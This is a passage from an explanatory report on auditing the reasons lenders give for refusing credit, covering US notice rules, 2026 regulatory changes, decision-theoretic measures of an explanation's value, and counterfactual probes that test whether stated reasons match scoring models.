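The apartment-price experiments showed that more detail does not necessarily lead to better decisions. But the commentary offers no evidence that four reasons is the right limit. It also does not require lenders to find out whether applicants catch more errors when they receive notices.

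### Key factors behind a credit score

A refused applicant may receive a separate list under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the federal law on credit reports. If a lender bases a refusal even partly on a credit report and has used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it. The list generally has up to four factors, or five if the number of recent enquiries is one of them. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the statute's definition, which requires the factors to be in order of their effect on the score. Employers, landlords and insurers who act on credit reports also have duties under the FCRA.

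According to the commentary, disclosing the key factors behind a credit score doesn't fulfil a lender's duty under ECOA to give the principal reasons for its decision. Suppose a credit agency gives an applicant a low score because of many recent enquiries, but the lender refuses the loan because the applicant's income is too low. A list headed by "recent enquiries" would describe the score correctly but mislead the applicant about the refusal.

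US applicants receive both lists, so they avoid some of the trouble German applicants had with SCHUFA. The lender cannot leave the explanation to the agency, and the applicant receives the factors behind the score without first having to show that the score was decisive. An auditor should check the lists separately, because the data behind them may come from different companies.

### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

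In 2022 the CFPB addressed what lenders must do when nobody can tell why a machine learning model refused an applicant. It said that lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, that they may not use a model so complex that they cannot do so, and that failing to understand their own method is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB added that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, so lenders that rely on them must be able to validate the approximation.

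The 2023 circular dealt with lenders that tick the nearest reason on a sample form. If a model refused someone because of their profession, the CFPB wrote, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender saw profession as a sign of future earnings. Similarly, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or goods, rather than just "purchasing history".

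The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents that the agency withdrew that day while it reviewed its guidance. The withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

The withdrawal did not change lenders' legal duties, because the circulars had never created any. They explained the statute, Regulation B and the commentary, and the main rules still apply. For example, the ban on ticking the closest available reason comes from Appendix C. Reviewers have lost the agency's clear statement that lenders must validate after-the-fact explanations, along with its worked examples. They can still argue that a lender cannot know whether its reasons "accurately describe" the scored factors unless it has checked. The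 National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice for lawyers on using the withdrawn documents in court.

### What changed in 2026

The CFPB amended Regulation B twice in 2026. A rule of 22 April, as summarised on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful for disproportionately harming a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The summary lists no change to refusal notices. The rule took effect on 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautioned that courts might not accept the agency's reading of the statute.

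The rule still limits what a reviewer can do with a notice, even though the notice contains the same information as before. Suppose many refusals cite length of residence, and recent immigrants are refused far more often than others as a result. Under the old regulation, an examiner could have treated this pattern as possible discrimination by effect and asked the lender to justify the factor. The examiner would now need evidence of intent.

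Opponents have challenged the rule in at least two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed one, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a later case, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on 29 October.

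A second rule, issued on 1 May, cut the data that lenders must report about small-business loans. It removed the reasons for refusals, among other items. A regulator could have used those data to compare the reasons that different lenders gave to similar businesses and decide which lenders to examine more closely.

### Has anyone compared the reasons with the models?

Little is public about how lenders' reasons for refusal are checked. The closest thing to a systematic check is the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a special edition on examinations of institutions that use credit scoring models, including machine-learning ones. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) interprets it as the agency's clearest directions so far on how to derive reasons from such models, and concludes that lenders would have to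 test and validate their reasons rigorously. *Supervisory Highlights* reports don't name the lenders, so outsiders cannot repeat the checks.

Further evidence of this kind may be slow to appear. *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* (Berry, 2026) reported in June that the CFPB had removed supervisory reports from its website. Hudson Cook's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026) cited a report that the agency expected to conduct fewer than 70 examinations that year, all remotely. The agency averaged more than 600 "supervisory events" a year from 2020 to 2024, though that category may be broader than examinations.

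Courts and other agencies have occasionally questioned lenders' stated reasons. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a federal appeals court found that a lender's stated reason, insufficient credit references, was misleading or at best too vague. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had cut customers' credit limits partly because they shopped at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that included inaccurate refusal notices. These cases show that a false or vague reason can have legal consequences, but not how often lenders' reasons fail to match their models. Measuring that requires changing the inputs and rerunning the models.

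### State law

State attorneys general and regulators can enforce federal consumer finance law, and some states are doing more of this enforcement. In 2026, California's legislature passed a bill to strengthen the state's enforcement against discrimination in lending and housing (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). The bill does not address the quality of lenders' stated reasons for refusing credit.

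Colorado tried to require principal reasons for decisions well beyond credit. Its AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, covered important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, insurance and loans. A company that used a high-risk AI system in such a decision would have had to state the principal reasons for an unfavourable result, how far the system contributed to it and what data the system used. The person affected would have been able to correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

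Those duties never took effect. The legislature postponed them from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 it replaced the act with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. Under the new law, companies will still have to describe the part an automated system played in an unfavourable decision, and people will be able to correct their data and ask for human review. Until 2027, a Colorado applicant who is refused credit must rely mainly on the federal notice.

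## Choosing the decision and measuring what an explanation adds

A refusal notice can comply with European or US law without helping anyone make a better decision. To find out whether an explanation helps, a reviewer must first choose the decision it should improve and define what counts as deciding well. *Explanations are a Means to an End*, by Guo and colleagues, provides a method for this from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty.

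### Writing down the decision

The method starts with the available actions, the possible states of the world, a payoff for each combination of the two, and the probability of each state before anyone looks at the case. The reviewer also lists the evidence available without the explanation. For a case handler who reviews refusals at the invented lender, the list might look like this:

- Actions: uphold the refusal or reverse it.
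- States: the refusal is right or wrong.
- Payoffs: reversing a wrong refusal earns 1, reversing a right one costs 1, and upholding a refusal earns 0.
- Starting probability: 20 of every 100 refusals are wrong.
- Evidence without the explanation: the application, the credit file and the score.

The reviewer has to define a "wrong" refusal in a way that someone can check. Here, a refusal is wrong if the applicant would score at least 60 once the lender corrected her file. The lender might prefer to define it by whether she would have repaid the loan, but nobody can observe that because she never got one.

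Test participants also need to know the payoffs. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that researchers can judge participants against the best decision only if the participants were given enough information to identify it. A handler who thinks a mistaken reversal would be a disaster will reverse very few refusals. An auditor who counts wrongly reversed and wrongly upheld refusals equally might then blame the explanation for the handler's caution.

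### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues compare real people with an ideal reasoner, who knows how often each piece of evidence goes with each state and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If this reasoner sees no evidence about individual cases, the best they can do is take the same action every time:

R(∅) = the highest value, over all actions a, of E[u(a, s)]

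Here u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in state s, and E means the average. Reversing all 100 refusals would earn 20 − 80 = −60, and upholding them all would earn 0, so R(∅) is 0.

A signal V, meaning any piece of evidence, lets the reasoner choose a different action for each thing they might observe, v:

R(V) = the average, over all v, of the highest value of E[u(a, s) | v]

Suppose the credit file conflicts with the application in 24 of the 100 cases. Of those 24 refusals, 18 are wrong, compared with 2 of the other 76. The ideal reasoner reverses the 24, upholds the rest and scores 18 − 6 = 12.

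The **theoretical value** is R(X) − R(∅), where X is all the evidence about the case. In this example it is 12 per 100 refusals. It is the same for every explanation, because it measures the most anyone could gain by telling the cases apart. If it is close to zero, an auditor has little reason to expect an explanation to help with that decision.

The **human-complementary value** is R(X) − R(Aᴴ), where Aᴴ is the decisions people make without the explanation. It measures how much of the possible gain those decisions leave unused. Suppose unaided handlers reverse 10 wrong refusals and 10 right ones. An ideal reasoner who saw only their decisions would know that half the refusals they reversed were wrong, compared with a fifth of all refusals. The handlers had therefore noticed something, but at these payoffs, a reversal with a 50 per cent chance of being right gains nothing on average. R(Aᴴ)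 is therefore 0, and all 12 is still available. If handlers also know things that aren't in the file, such as what the applicant told them by phone, the ideal reasoner needs to see their decisions as well, and R(X ∪ Aᴴ) replaces R(X).

The **behavioural value** is B(with) − B(without), the gain in real people's average payoff from having the explanation. Estimating it normally requires a randomised trial. Suppose the lender tries two explanations, A and B:

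| | Wrong refusals reversed, of 20 | Right refusals reversed, of 80 | All reversals | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Explanation A | 14 | 8 | 22 | 6 |
| Explanation B | 14 | 14 | 28 | 0 |

Explanation A is decision-relevant because it adds the value of 6 correct reversals per 100 refusals, half of what the ideal reasoner could gain. Explanation B is decorative at these payoffs because handlers who see it reverse four more wrong refusals but also make four more mistakes, which cancel the gain. Reading an explanation takes time, so even A is worth using only if the reading time per case is worth less than 0.06 of a correct reversal.

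Comparing the three values can show why an explanation failed. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Most explanations added almost nothing to the information already in people's own decisions, and none changed average accuracy by more than about 2 percentage points. The original researchers could have predicted this by collecting unaided decisions first.

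An explanation's value also depends on what its reader already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the same information can be useful to a novice and worth almost nothing to an expert who already has it. Two pieces of information can also be worth more together than separately. A letter naming the missed payment may not help a handler who knows nothing else about the applicant, but a handler who remembers another customer with a similar name could use it to spot the error.

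### A medical example

Guo and colleagues apply the method to a doctor who must decide whether a patient needs a biopsy. Ordering a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not ordering one scores 0.5 either way, so the doctor should order a biopsy only if the disease is more likely than not. They chose 0.5 for illustration. They used chest X-rays and patient records from two hospital datasets, and used blood tests to determine whether each patient had a heart problem.

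The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the ideal reasoner could achieve without looking at individual patients, and large enough to make explanations worth considering. The researchers then tested four kinds: LIME, SHAP, the most similar patient with the same prediction, and the most similar patient with a different one. They measured the information in each explanation Z by itself as R(Z) − R(∅). The similar patients were more informative than LIME or SHAP, but all four explanations contained much less information than the full patient data.

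The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that the human decisions captured little beyond the overall frequency of the disease. However, the researchers simulated these decisions by applying fixed rules to radiology reports, rather than using doctors' decisions about real biopsies. They also did not give the explanations to doctors, so they could not measure behavioural value.

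Images make these values hard to estimate. No two X-rays are identical, so a simple calculation would match each image to its one known outcome, and the ideal reasoner would appear never to make a mistake. To avoid this, the researchers grouped similar images, estimated the probability of disease in each group from one part of the data and tested the result on the rest. They kept the grouping with the highest payoff among those that did almost as well on the second part as on the first. They warn that a later trial should show people the same grouped evidence, because the original images may contain information that the ideal reasoner lacked.

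Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, instead train an algorithm to predict the state from the evidence and use its predictions as the ideal reasoner's beliefs. This also works for free text, such as an applicant's letter of complaint. With either approach, an auditor should treat the result as an estimate, since a poor grouping or a weak algorithm can make the evidence look less useful than it is.

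### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a system's input and output is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has both:

R(X ∪ Ŷ ∪ Z) = R(X ∪ Ŷ)

Here Ŷ is the system's output. The reasoner could compute the explanation Z from X and Ŷ, so having it doesn't allow any decision they couldn't make without it. For example, a letter may truthfully tell a handler that the applicant would have got the loan if she hadn't missed a payment. An ideal handler with her file and the formula would already have worked that out. If the reasoner has all the system's inputs, the output adds nothing either.

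The result follows from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. For every decision, a signal is worth at least as much as any signal that someone can produce from it without knowing the true state.

Explanations can still help real people, who may not notice everything in a file or may choose badly even when they know the odds. A handler with forty pages and ten minutes might miss the disputed payment unless a letter pointed it out. The letter would contain no new facts, but the handler would not have to search for the important one. Anyone who expects such an explanation to help is assuming that its readers fall short of the ideal in some way. An auditor can ask the provider to state that assumption and then test it.

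### When the reviewer does not know the model

The proof assumes that the ideal reasoner knows how the system behaves. An auditor may not, and may want to learn about the model itself, such as whether the lender's formula uses time at the address. One applicant's file and her refusal aren't enough to tell, because a formula could have refused her whether or not it used time at the address. A truthful statement that she would have got the loan with a little over thirteen years at her address shows that the formula does use it. The auditor could not have computed that statement from her file and the refusal, so the no-gain result doesn't apply.

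Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, prove that one counterfactual explanation is enough to answer this kind of question for a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a cut-off. The counterfactual must be the nearest point at which the decision changes, measured in a straight line across all the inputs. For the refused applicant, that point is:

- about €55 more income;
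- 0.82 fewer missed payments;
- 0.014 percentage points less credit use;
- one more month at her address.

This would be useless advice, since nobody can have 0.18 missed payments. But the changes are proportional to the formula's weights, and an input with no weight would not change, so the auditor can infer from the extra month that the formula uses time at the address.

Without explanations, the auditor could compare pairs of applicants who differ only in time at the address. If that difference changed the decision in 1 per cent of pairs, she would need to test about 300 random pairs for a 95 per cent chance of finding a pair with different decisions. Not every kind of explanation reduces this work. An "anchor" gives a range of inputs within which the decision stays the same. Yadav and colleagues show that, in the worst case, anchors help the auditor no more than the decisions alone, although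 typical anchors reduced the number of queries in their experiments.

Guo and colleagues also tried an audit in which the unknown state was a fact about the model. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, then asked a reviewer, also a language model, to tell which of the two had produced a text. The explanations described the patterns that were most active inside the model. Three patterns provided nearly all the available information, but the reviewer's accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three patterns and 4 with five. Because the reviewer was a language model, the experiment does not show how much a human auditor would gain.

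The proof in *XAudit* makes the strong assumptions that the auditor knows the model is linear and that the provider tells the truth. A dishonest lender could remove the extra month from its answer so that the formula appears to ignore time at the address. An auditor who can run the model can check for this by changing the inputs. If she has the whole model, the no-gain result applies again, so an explanation can save her time but can only tell her what she could work out herself.

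Competitors can learn from explanations in the same way, which is why trade secrets are a concern in the European cases. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) considers explanations that show how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. For a linear model, these responses are the weights, so a single explanation can reveal all of them.

### When mistakes have unequal costs

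The verdict on explanation B depends on the assumption that a mistaken reversal does as much harm as a correct one does good. If a correct reversal counts as 1 and a mistaken one as −c, unaided handlers score 10 − 10c per 100 refusals, handlers with A score 14 − 8c, and handlers with B score 14 − 14c. Subtracting the unaided score gives a value of 4 + 2c for A and 4 − 4c for B.

| Cost of a mistaken reversal | Payoff without an explanation | Payoff with A | Payoff with B | Value of A | Value of B |
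|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 12.4 | 11.2 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | −40 | −26 | −56 | 14 | −16 |

The handlers make the same decisions in all three rows, but Explanation B is decision-relevant in the first, decorative in the second and misleading in the third.

A lender might choose the last row. In the documentation for a well-known German credit dataset, hosted by the UCI Machine Learning Repository, accepting a bad customer counts as five times worse than turning away a good one. A consumer regulator might consider a wrong refusal the greater harm and choose the first row. The auditor should set the ratio before seeing the results, so that no one can pick the ratio that gives the verdict they want.

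The last row also shows why auditors should compare explanations with simple rules. Explanation A appears to be worth 14, but handlers who use it lose 26, while a handler who upheld every refusal would lose nothing. Even the ideal reasoner would uphold them all, because reversing the 24 conflicting cases would yield 18 − 30 = −12. A's theoretical value is therefore zero, and it looks valuable only because unaided handlers reverse far too many refusals. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling people how common each state is might help just as much. Handlers who knew the costs would probably also reverse fewer refusals, so an auditor should not assume that they behave the same way in every row.

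Medical researchers use a similar calculation, called net benefit. They multiply the number of false alarms by t/(1 − t), where t is the probability of disease above which a doctor should act, and subtract the result from the number of correct detections. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) explains that a threshold of 10 per cent means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. It recommends comparing a model with treating everyone and treating no one. For the handler, the weight is c, so the threshold is c/(1 + c). The handler should reverse a refusal if the probability that it is wrong is above 50 per cent for c = 1, or above 83 per cent for c = 5.

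If people disagree about the costs, an auditor can plot the result for a range of them with decision curves or cost curves, which *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares. Some conclusions don't depend on the cost ratio. Handlers reverse 14 wrong refusals with either explanation but make fewer mistakes with A, so A is better than B whenever mistakes cost anything. Whether B is better than no explanation does depend on the ratio, so the lender and the regulator could still disagree about that.

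### Satisfaction, trust and changed decisions

Counting changed decisions would rank the explanations wrongly in this example. Explanation B adds eight reversals and A adds only two, so B would seem four times as effective. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often people changed their minds after seeing its advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. Some newer measures separate good changes from bad ones, but auditors still need payoffs to tell whether the good changes outweigh the bad.

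*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a close parallel to Explanation B in an experiment with 320 people. Participants followed an AI's predictions more often when it added a neutral written explanation, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. They became more willing to follow its wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

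Trust and confidence can also mislead, because both can rise when the system is wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 49.8 per cent of questions correctly after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing its explanation, although their confidence rose. The placebo explanations in the pension experiment showed that satisfaction can mislead too.

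An explanation that people like can draw their attention away from the evidence. Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) welcomed the explanations, and several linked them to greater trust. But eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. The explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted the AI's recommendations.

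Ratings can still help an auditor interpret a trial. If handlers find explanation A tedious, they may stop reading it after the trial, and the lender would lose the gain the trial measured.

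## Checking stated reasons in scoring models by changing the inputs

An explanation of a refusal also implies how the system would treat other applicants. The letter about the short time at the address implies that the invented lender would approve an otherwise identical applicant who had lived there much longer. A reviewer can test this with a counterfactual probe, which means changing one input, running the scoring system again and comparing the result with what the explanation implies. The reviewer has to be able to submit cases and read the decisions, but doesn't need to see the formula.

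### The probe, step by step

1. Draw a random sample of real refusals.
2. Record the explanation that the lender gave for each.
3. Write down what each explanation implies about altered versions of the case.
4. Resubmit the unaltered case, to confirm that the system still refuses it.
5. Change one input to a value that a real applicant could have, and run the system again.
6. Compare the new decision with the prediction.

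The third step takes the most judgement. The letter about the address could mean that a longer stay would have got the applicant the loan, or only that her short stay lowered her score. The second claim is weaker, and it is true because each extra year adds 3 points. Shanklin and colleagues argue that any test of faithfulness depends on what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on that claim and how to combine the results. A reviewer should settle all three before running any tests, because otherwise a lender can switch to the weaker claim once the stronger one fails.

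Suppose the reviewer takes the letter in its stronger sense. The applicant left her parents' home ten years ago, so she could have lived at her current address for at most ten years. For the inputs the letter doesn't mention, the reviewer tries changes about as large as a plausible mistake in her file.

| Input | In the letter? | Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | Yes | 10 years instead of 5 | 50 | Refuse |
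| Missed payments | No | None instead of 1 | 65 | Approve |
| Credit in use | No | 30 per cent instead of 60 | 50 | Refuse |
| Income | No | €45,000 instead of €40,000 | 45 | Refuse |

Changing the reason the letter gives doesn't change the decision, but changing a factor it leaves out does, so the letter fails both tests. Both tests are necessary because a letter could correctly state that fourteen years at the address would have been enough and still omit the missed payment.

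Which changes are realistic depends on the purpose of the explanation. To find out whether a wrong entry caused the refusal, the reviewer should try values that a corrected file might contain. To check advice about getting a loan next year, the reviewer should try values the applicant could reach by then.

### Measuring influence

The table compares changes of different kinds, and nobody can say whether five years at an address is a larger change than one missed payment. A common scale comes from Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, who measure how often an input is "pivotal" to a person's result. The influence of an input is the probability that the output changes when the reviewer replaces that input with values drawn from a stated set of alternatives:

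influence of input i = Pr[ decision(x with input i replaced by u) ≠ decision(x) ]

Here x is the applicant's file and u is a value drawn at random from the set. Suppose the reviewer draws from all the lender's applicants, of whom 60 per cent have no missed payments and 10 per cent have lived at their address long enough to bring her score to 60. Her missed payment then has an influence of 0.6 on her refusal, and her time at the address 0.1.

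An influence figure depends on the set of alternatives the reviewer draws from as much as on the formula, so it has no clear meaning unless that set is stated. Everyone in that 10 per cent has lived at their address for more than thirteen years, which is impossible for someone who left home ten years ago. If the reviewer draws only from people who left home as recently as she did, the influence of time at the address falls to zero.

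The lender's formula always treats the same file in the same way, so the uncertainty comes from which replacement values the reviewer happens to draw. If the true influence is p and the reviewer makes n draws, the standard error of the estimate is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.29 for 3 draws and 0.05 for 100. Three draws are too few to reliably rank even two inputs with very different influence. Time at the address has a sixth of the missed payment's influence, but with three draws each, there is about a 15 per cent chance that it would change the decision at least as often. With 100 draws each, this would almost never happen.

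If the decision never changes, the formula gives a misleading estimated error of zero. An input with an influence of 3 per cent still has nearly a 5 per cent chance of leaving the decision unchanged in all of 100 draws. If an input has few possible values, the reviewer can avoid sampling by running each value once and weighting the results by how common each value is.

### How many refusals to test

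Suppose 5 per cent of the lender's letters give a false reason. If the reviewer draws n letters at random, the chance that none of them gives a false reason is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 letters this is just under 5 per cent, so the reviewer has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one false reason. For the same chance, the reviewer needs 29 letters if 10 per cent give a false reason, and 299 if 1 per cent do.

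These figures hold only if the probe detects every false letter. If it detects only half of them, the reviewer needs 119 cases instead of 59.

A lender can pass the test and still be sending false letters. If it sends 10,000 refusals a year and 400 give false reasons, it has about a 9 per cent chance of passing a test of 59 letters. Rare groups need their own samples. If recent immigrants make up 3 per cent of refusals, a random sample of 59 will contain fewer than two of them on average, and a fault that affects only them will probably go undetected.

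Applicants who pool the letters they have received are in a much weaker position than a reviewer who can submit altered cases. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies auditors and groups of users who collect decisions with their explanations and check whether they are consistent. The number of cases they need can be impractically large when the system has many inputs, because an explanation of one decision may hold only for very similar people, and with hundreds of inputs hardly anyone in the pool will be similar enough. A reviewer who can submit cases avoids this problem by making up a very similar applicant.

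### Applicants who could not exist

Some inputs cannot be changed alone. Credit use is the balance divided by the limit, so lowering it while leaving the other two unchanged produces a file that no applicant could have. A complex model may respond to such a file in ways it never responds to real ones. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, therefore treat balance, limit and credit use as one block. If the applicant owes €6,000 on a limit of €10,000, a reviewer who wants to test credit use of 10 per cent should lower the balance to €1,000 and recalculate.

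Other inputs only tend to go together. People without missed payments usually also use less of their credit, but a person can have a clean record and high credit use. Whether to change both inputs depends on the question. If a missed payment on an applicant's file belongs to somebody else, the reviewer should remove it and leave her credit use alone, because correcting the file would change only the missed payment.

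### Inputs that matter only together

Changing one input at a time can also miss a real cause. Suppose the lender buys records from two credit agencies and subtracts 30 points if either one reports a missed payment. If both report one for the applicant, clearing only one record leaves her score unchanged, so each record has an influence of zero, even though clearing both would get her the loan. Shanklin and colleagues note that this problem arises with any penalty that applies when either of two factors is bad. The joint penalty in their credit example is the opposite case, because improving either factor removes it completely.

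Datta and colleagues deal with such cases by measuring the joint influence of a set of inputs. This is difficult when a model has many inputs, because the number of sets grows quickly. Four inputs make 6 pairs, 50 make 1,225 and 500 make 124,750. A reviewer can reduce the work by grouping inputs that describe the same thing, such as all records of late payment, and changing each group as a whole.

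The reviewer can also test all the unnamed inputs at once by keeping the inputs that the letter names and copying everything else from an approved applicant. Suppose the approved applicant earns €40,000, has no missed payments and uses 40 per cent of their credit. With the refused applicant's five years at the address, the combined file scores 75 and the lender approves it, so five years was not enough to cause a refusal. The reviewer should choose an approved applicant who passed comfortably, because if the applicant had only just passed, almost any small disadvantage would lead to a refusal.

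### Proxies

A reviewer looking for discrimination may want to change an applicant's nationality, but the hypothetical lender's formula has no such input. Recent immigrants could still score poorly because they haven't lived at one address for long.

Datta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a removals company whose hiring system receives both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. The two are correlated, so an auditor cannot tell from past decisions which one the system uses. Replacing the gender recorded for women with random values leaves the number of women hired unchanged, while replacing their lifting ability with random values raises it. The system therefore uses lifting ability, which the company may be able to defend as a requirement of the job.

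The same method can show which input produces a gap in approval rates between groups, which testing a single refusal would not reveal. Suppose the lender approves 35 per cent of recent immigrants and 50 per cent of everyone else. The reviewer replaces each applicant's time at the address with a value drawn at random from all applicants and runs the system again. If the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5, time at the address accounts for most of it.

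### Several true answers

Many changes to an application can reverse the same refusal, and a lender can choose which to report. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, warn that a bank could emphasise changes that put the responsibility on the applicant, such as earning more, and play down those that would reveal an unlawful factor. Every reason the bank gave would still pass a test that changes only the inputs it named.

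The Bayreuth court that presumed businesses rely on the scores they buy also limited this freedom. Bauer and colleagues report that it ordered the credit agency to disclose what the score would have been without each item of data, so the agency itself would have to run a full set of single-input probes. However, a formula that uses income cannot calculate a score without one, so someone has to choose a substitute. The refused applicant would score −45 with an income of zero and 31 with the average income of €38,000. The disclosures would also not show the effect of the two matching credit records, because removing either one alone leaves the score unchanged.

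### When attribution methods disagree

Feature attributions are harder to test than counterfactuals because they assign each input a share of responsibility for a prediction, and different methods often assign different shares. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy had made refusal more likely according to one explanation and less likely according to another.

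The researchers then compared six methods on several datasets, including COMPAS and the German credit data. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on the German credit data, perhaps because it has twenty inputs and the COMPAS data has seven.

Two explanations can disagree without either being false, because they may use different comparison groups, such as the two averages that US rules allow. In a simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov compared an applicant with a broad group who had just passed and found that her recent serious delinquency contributed most to her worse score. When they compared her with people who had just passed despite similar delinquencies, her credit use contributed most.

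An institution could also choose its comparison data to make a sensitive input look unimportant, as Bauer and colleagues point out. A reviewer should therefore ask for the data and recalculate the attribution with another reasonable comparison group.

A positive SHAP value for an input means that the applicant's value, compared with the values in the background data, pushed the score up. It does not mean that raising the input would raise the score. To test the attribution fairly, a reviewer has to replace the applicant's value with values from the background data, both alone and in combination with changes to other inputs. Slightly raising the applicant's value instead could make a correct attribution look false.

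### A test of tools that lenders can buy

FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and researchers at Stanford ran the most extensive public test of explanation tools for consumer lending. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) trained several models on US credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017. They selected 3,000 credit card applicants whose chance of default was above 10 per cent according to one model, and treated them as refused. The task for five companies' tools and four open-source tools was to identify four reasons for each refusal.

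The researchers had no list of true reasons to compare with the stated ones, so they used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named inputs. If the model accepted this "neighbour", something other than the four inputs must have mattered. In the second, they changed the four inputs, mostly for the better, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. They repeated both tests with four inputs chosen at random.

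The table gives average results for the complex models and for a simple logistic model, which adds up a few weighted inputs. Good reasons produce low figures for neighbours and high ones for changed inputs.

| How the tool chose the reasons | Complex: model accepts neighbour | Complex: model accepts after changes | Logistic: model accepts neighbour | Logistic: model accepts after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
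| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

Changing the inputs that LIME gave as reasons reversed more refusals than changing SHAP's on the simple model, but LIME's reasons were little better than random ones on the complex models. A lender that validated a LIME-based tool on its old scorecard could therefore get much worse reasons from the same tool after switching to a more complex model.

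Ignoring whether SHAP values were positive or negative also made a large difference. Two of the tools ranked inputs only by the size of these values, so they could list something that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusing her. On the complex models, the worse of the two had 24 per cent of neighbours accepted, while no tool that used the largest positive values exceeded 6 per cent.

People who match on four inputs tend to resemble each other in other ways too, so a tool could do well on the neighbour test by naming inputs that the model ignores but that are correlated with those it uses. The other test partly corrects for this, because the researchers also changed the input most closely correlated with each named one. On the complex models, changing the named inputs lowered the predicted risk more than changing their close correlates did for every tool that used the largest positive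 SHAP values. For LIME, this was true only 56 per cent of the time.

Even with the best tool, changing the inputs it gave as reasons led the complex models to accept only 15 per cent of the applicants they had refused. Those models spread their weight over hundreds of inputs, and many of the applicants were probably far from approval. The strict test that exposed the letter about the address would therefore reject many sound explanations of a large model. For such models, a reviewer should record how far the score moves when the named inputs are changed, and compare that with how far it moves when unnamed inputs are changed at random.

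Even tools that did well disagreed with each other, so an applicant could receive quite different lists of reasons from two of them. On the complex models, two tools that used the largest positive SHAP values shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons, and two LIME tools shared an average of 0.3. Grouping similar inputs, such as different measures of loan balance, raised the average for the SHAP tools to about 2.3.

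The study did not cover the letters that applicants read. The data provider had masked the names of some inputs, so the researchers could not test how lenders turn technical inputs into standard phrases. Even if a tool identifies the right input, the lender may choose a phrase that misdescribes it. A reviewer who starts from the letter, as in the probe above, tests both the tool's choice of input and the lender's choice of phrase.

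### Comparing explanations with random ones

Comparing explanations with random ones has a longer history in image recognition. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. They replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers and produced the maps again. In another check, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new model, which could only memorise them. A map that explains what the model has learned should change in both cases.

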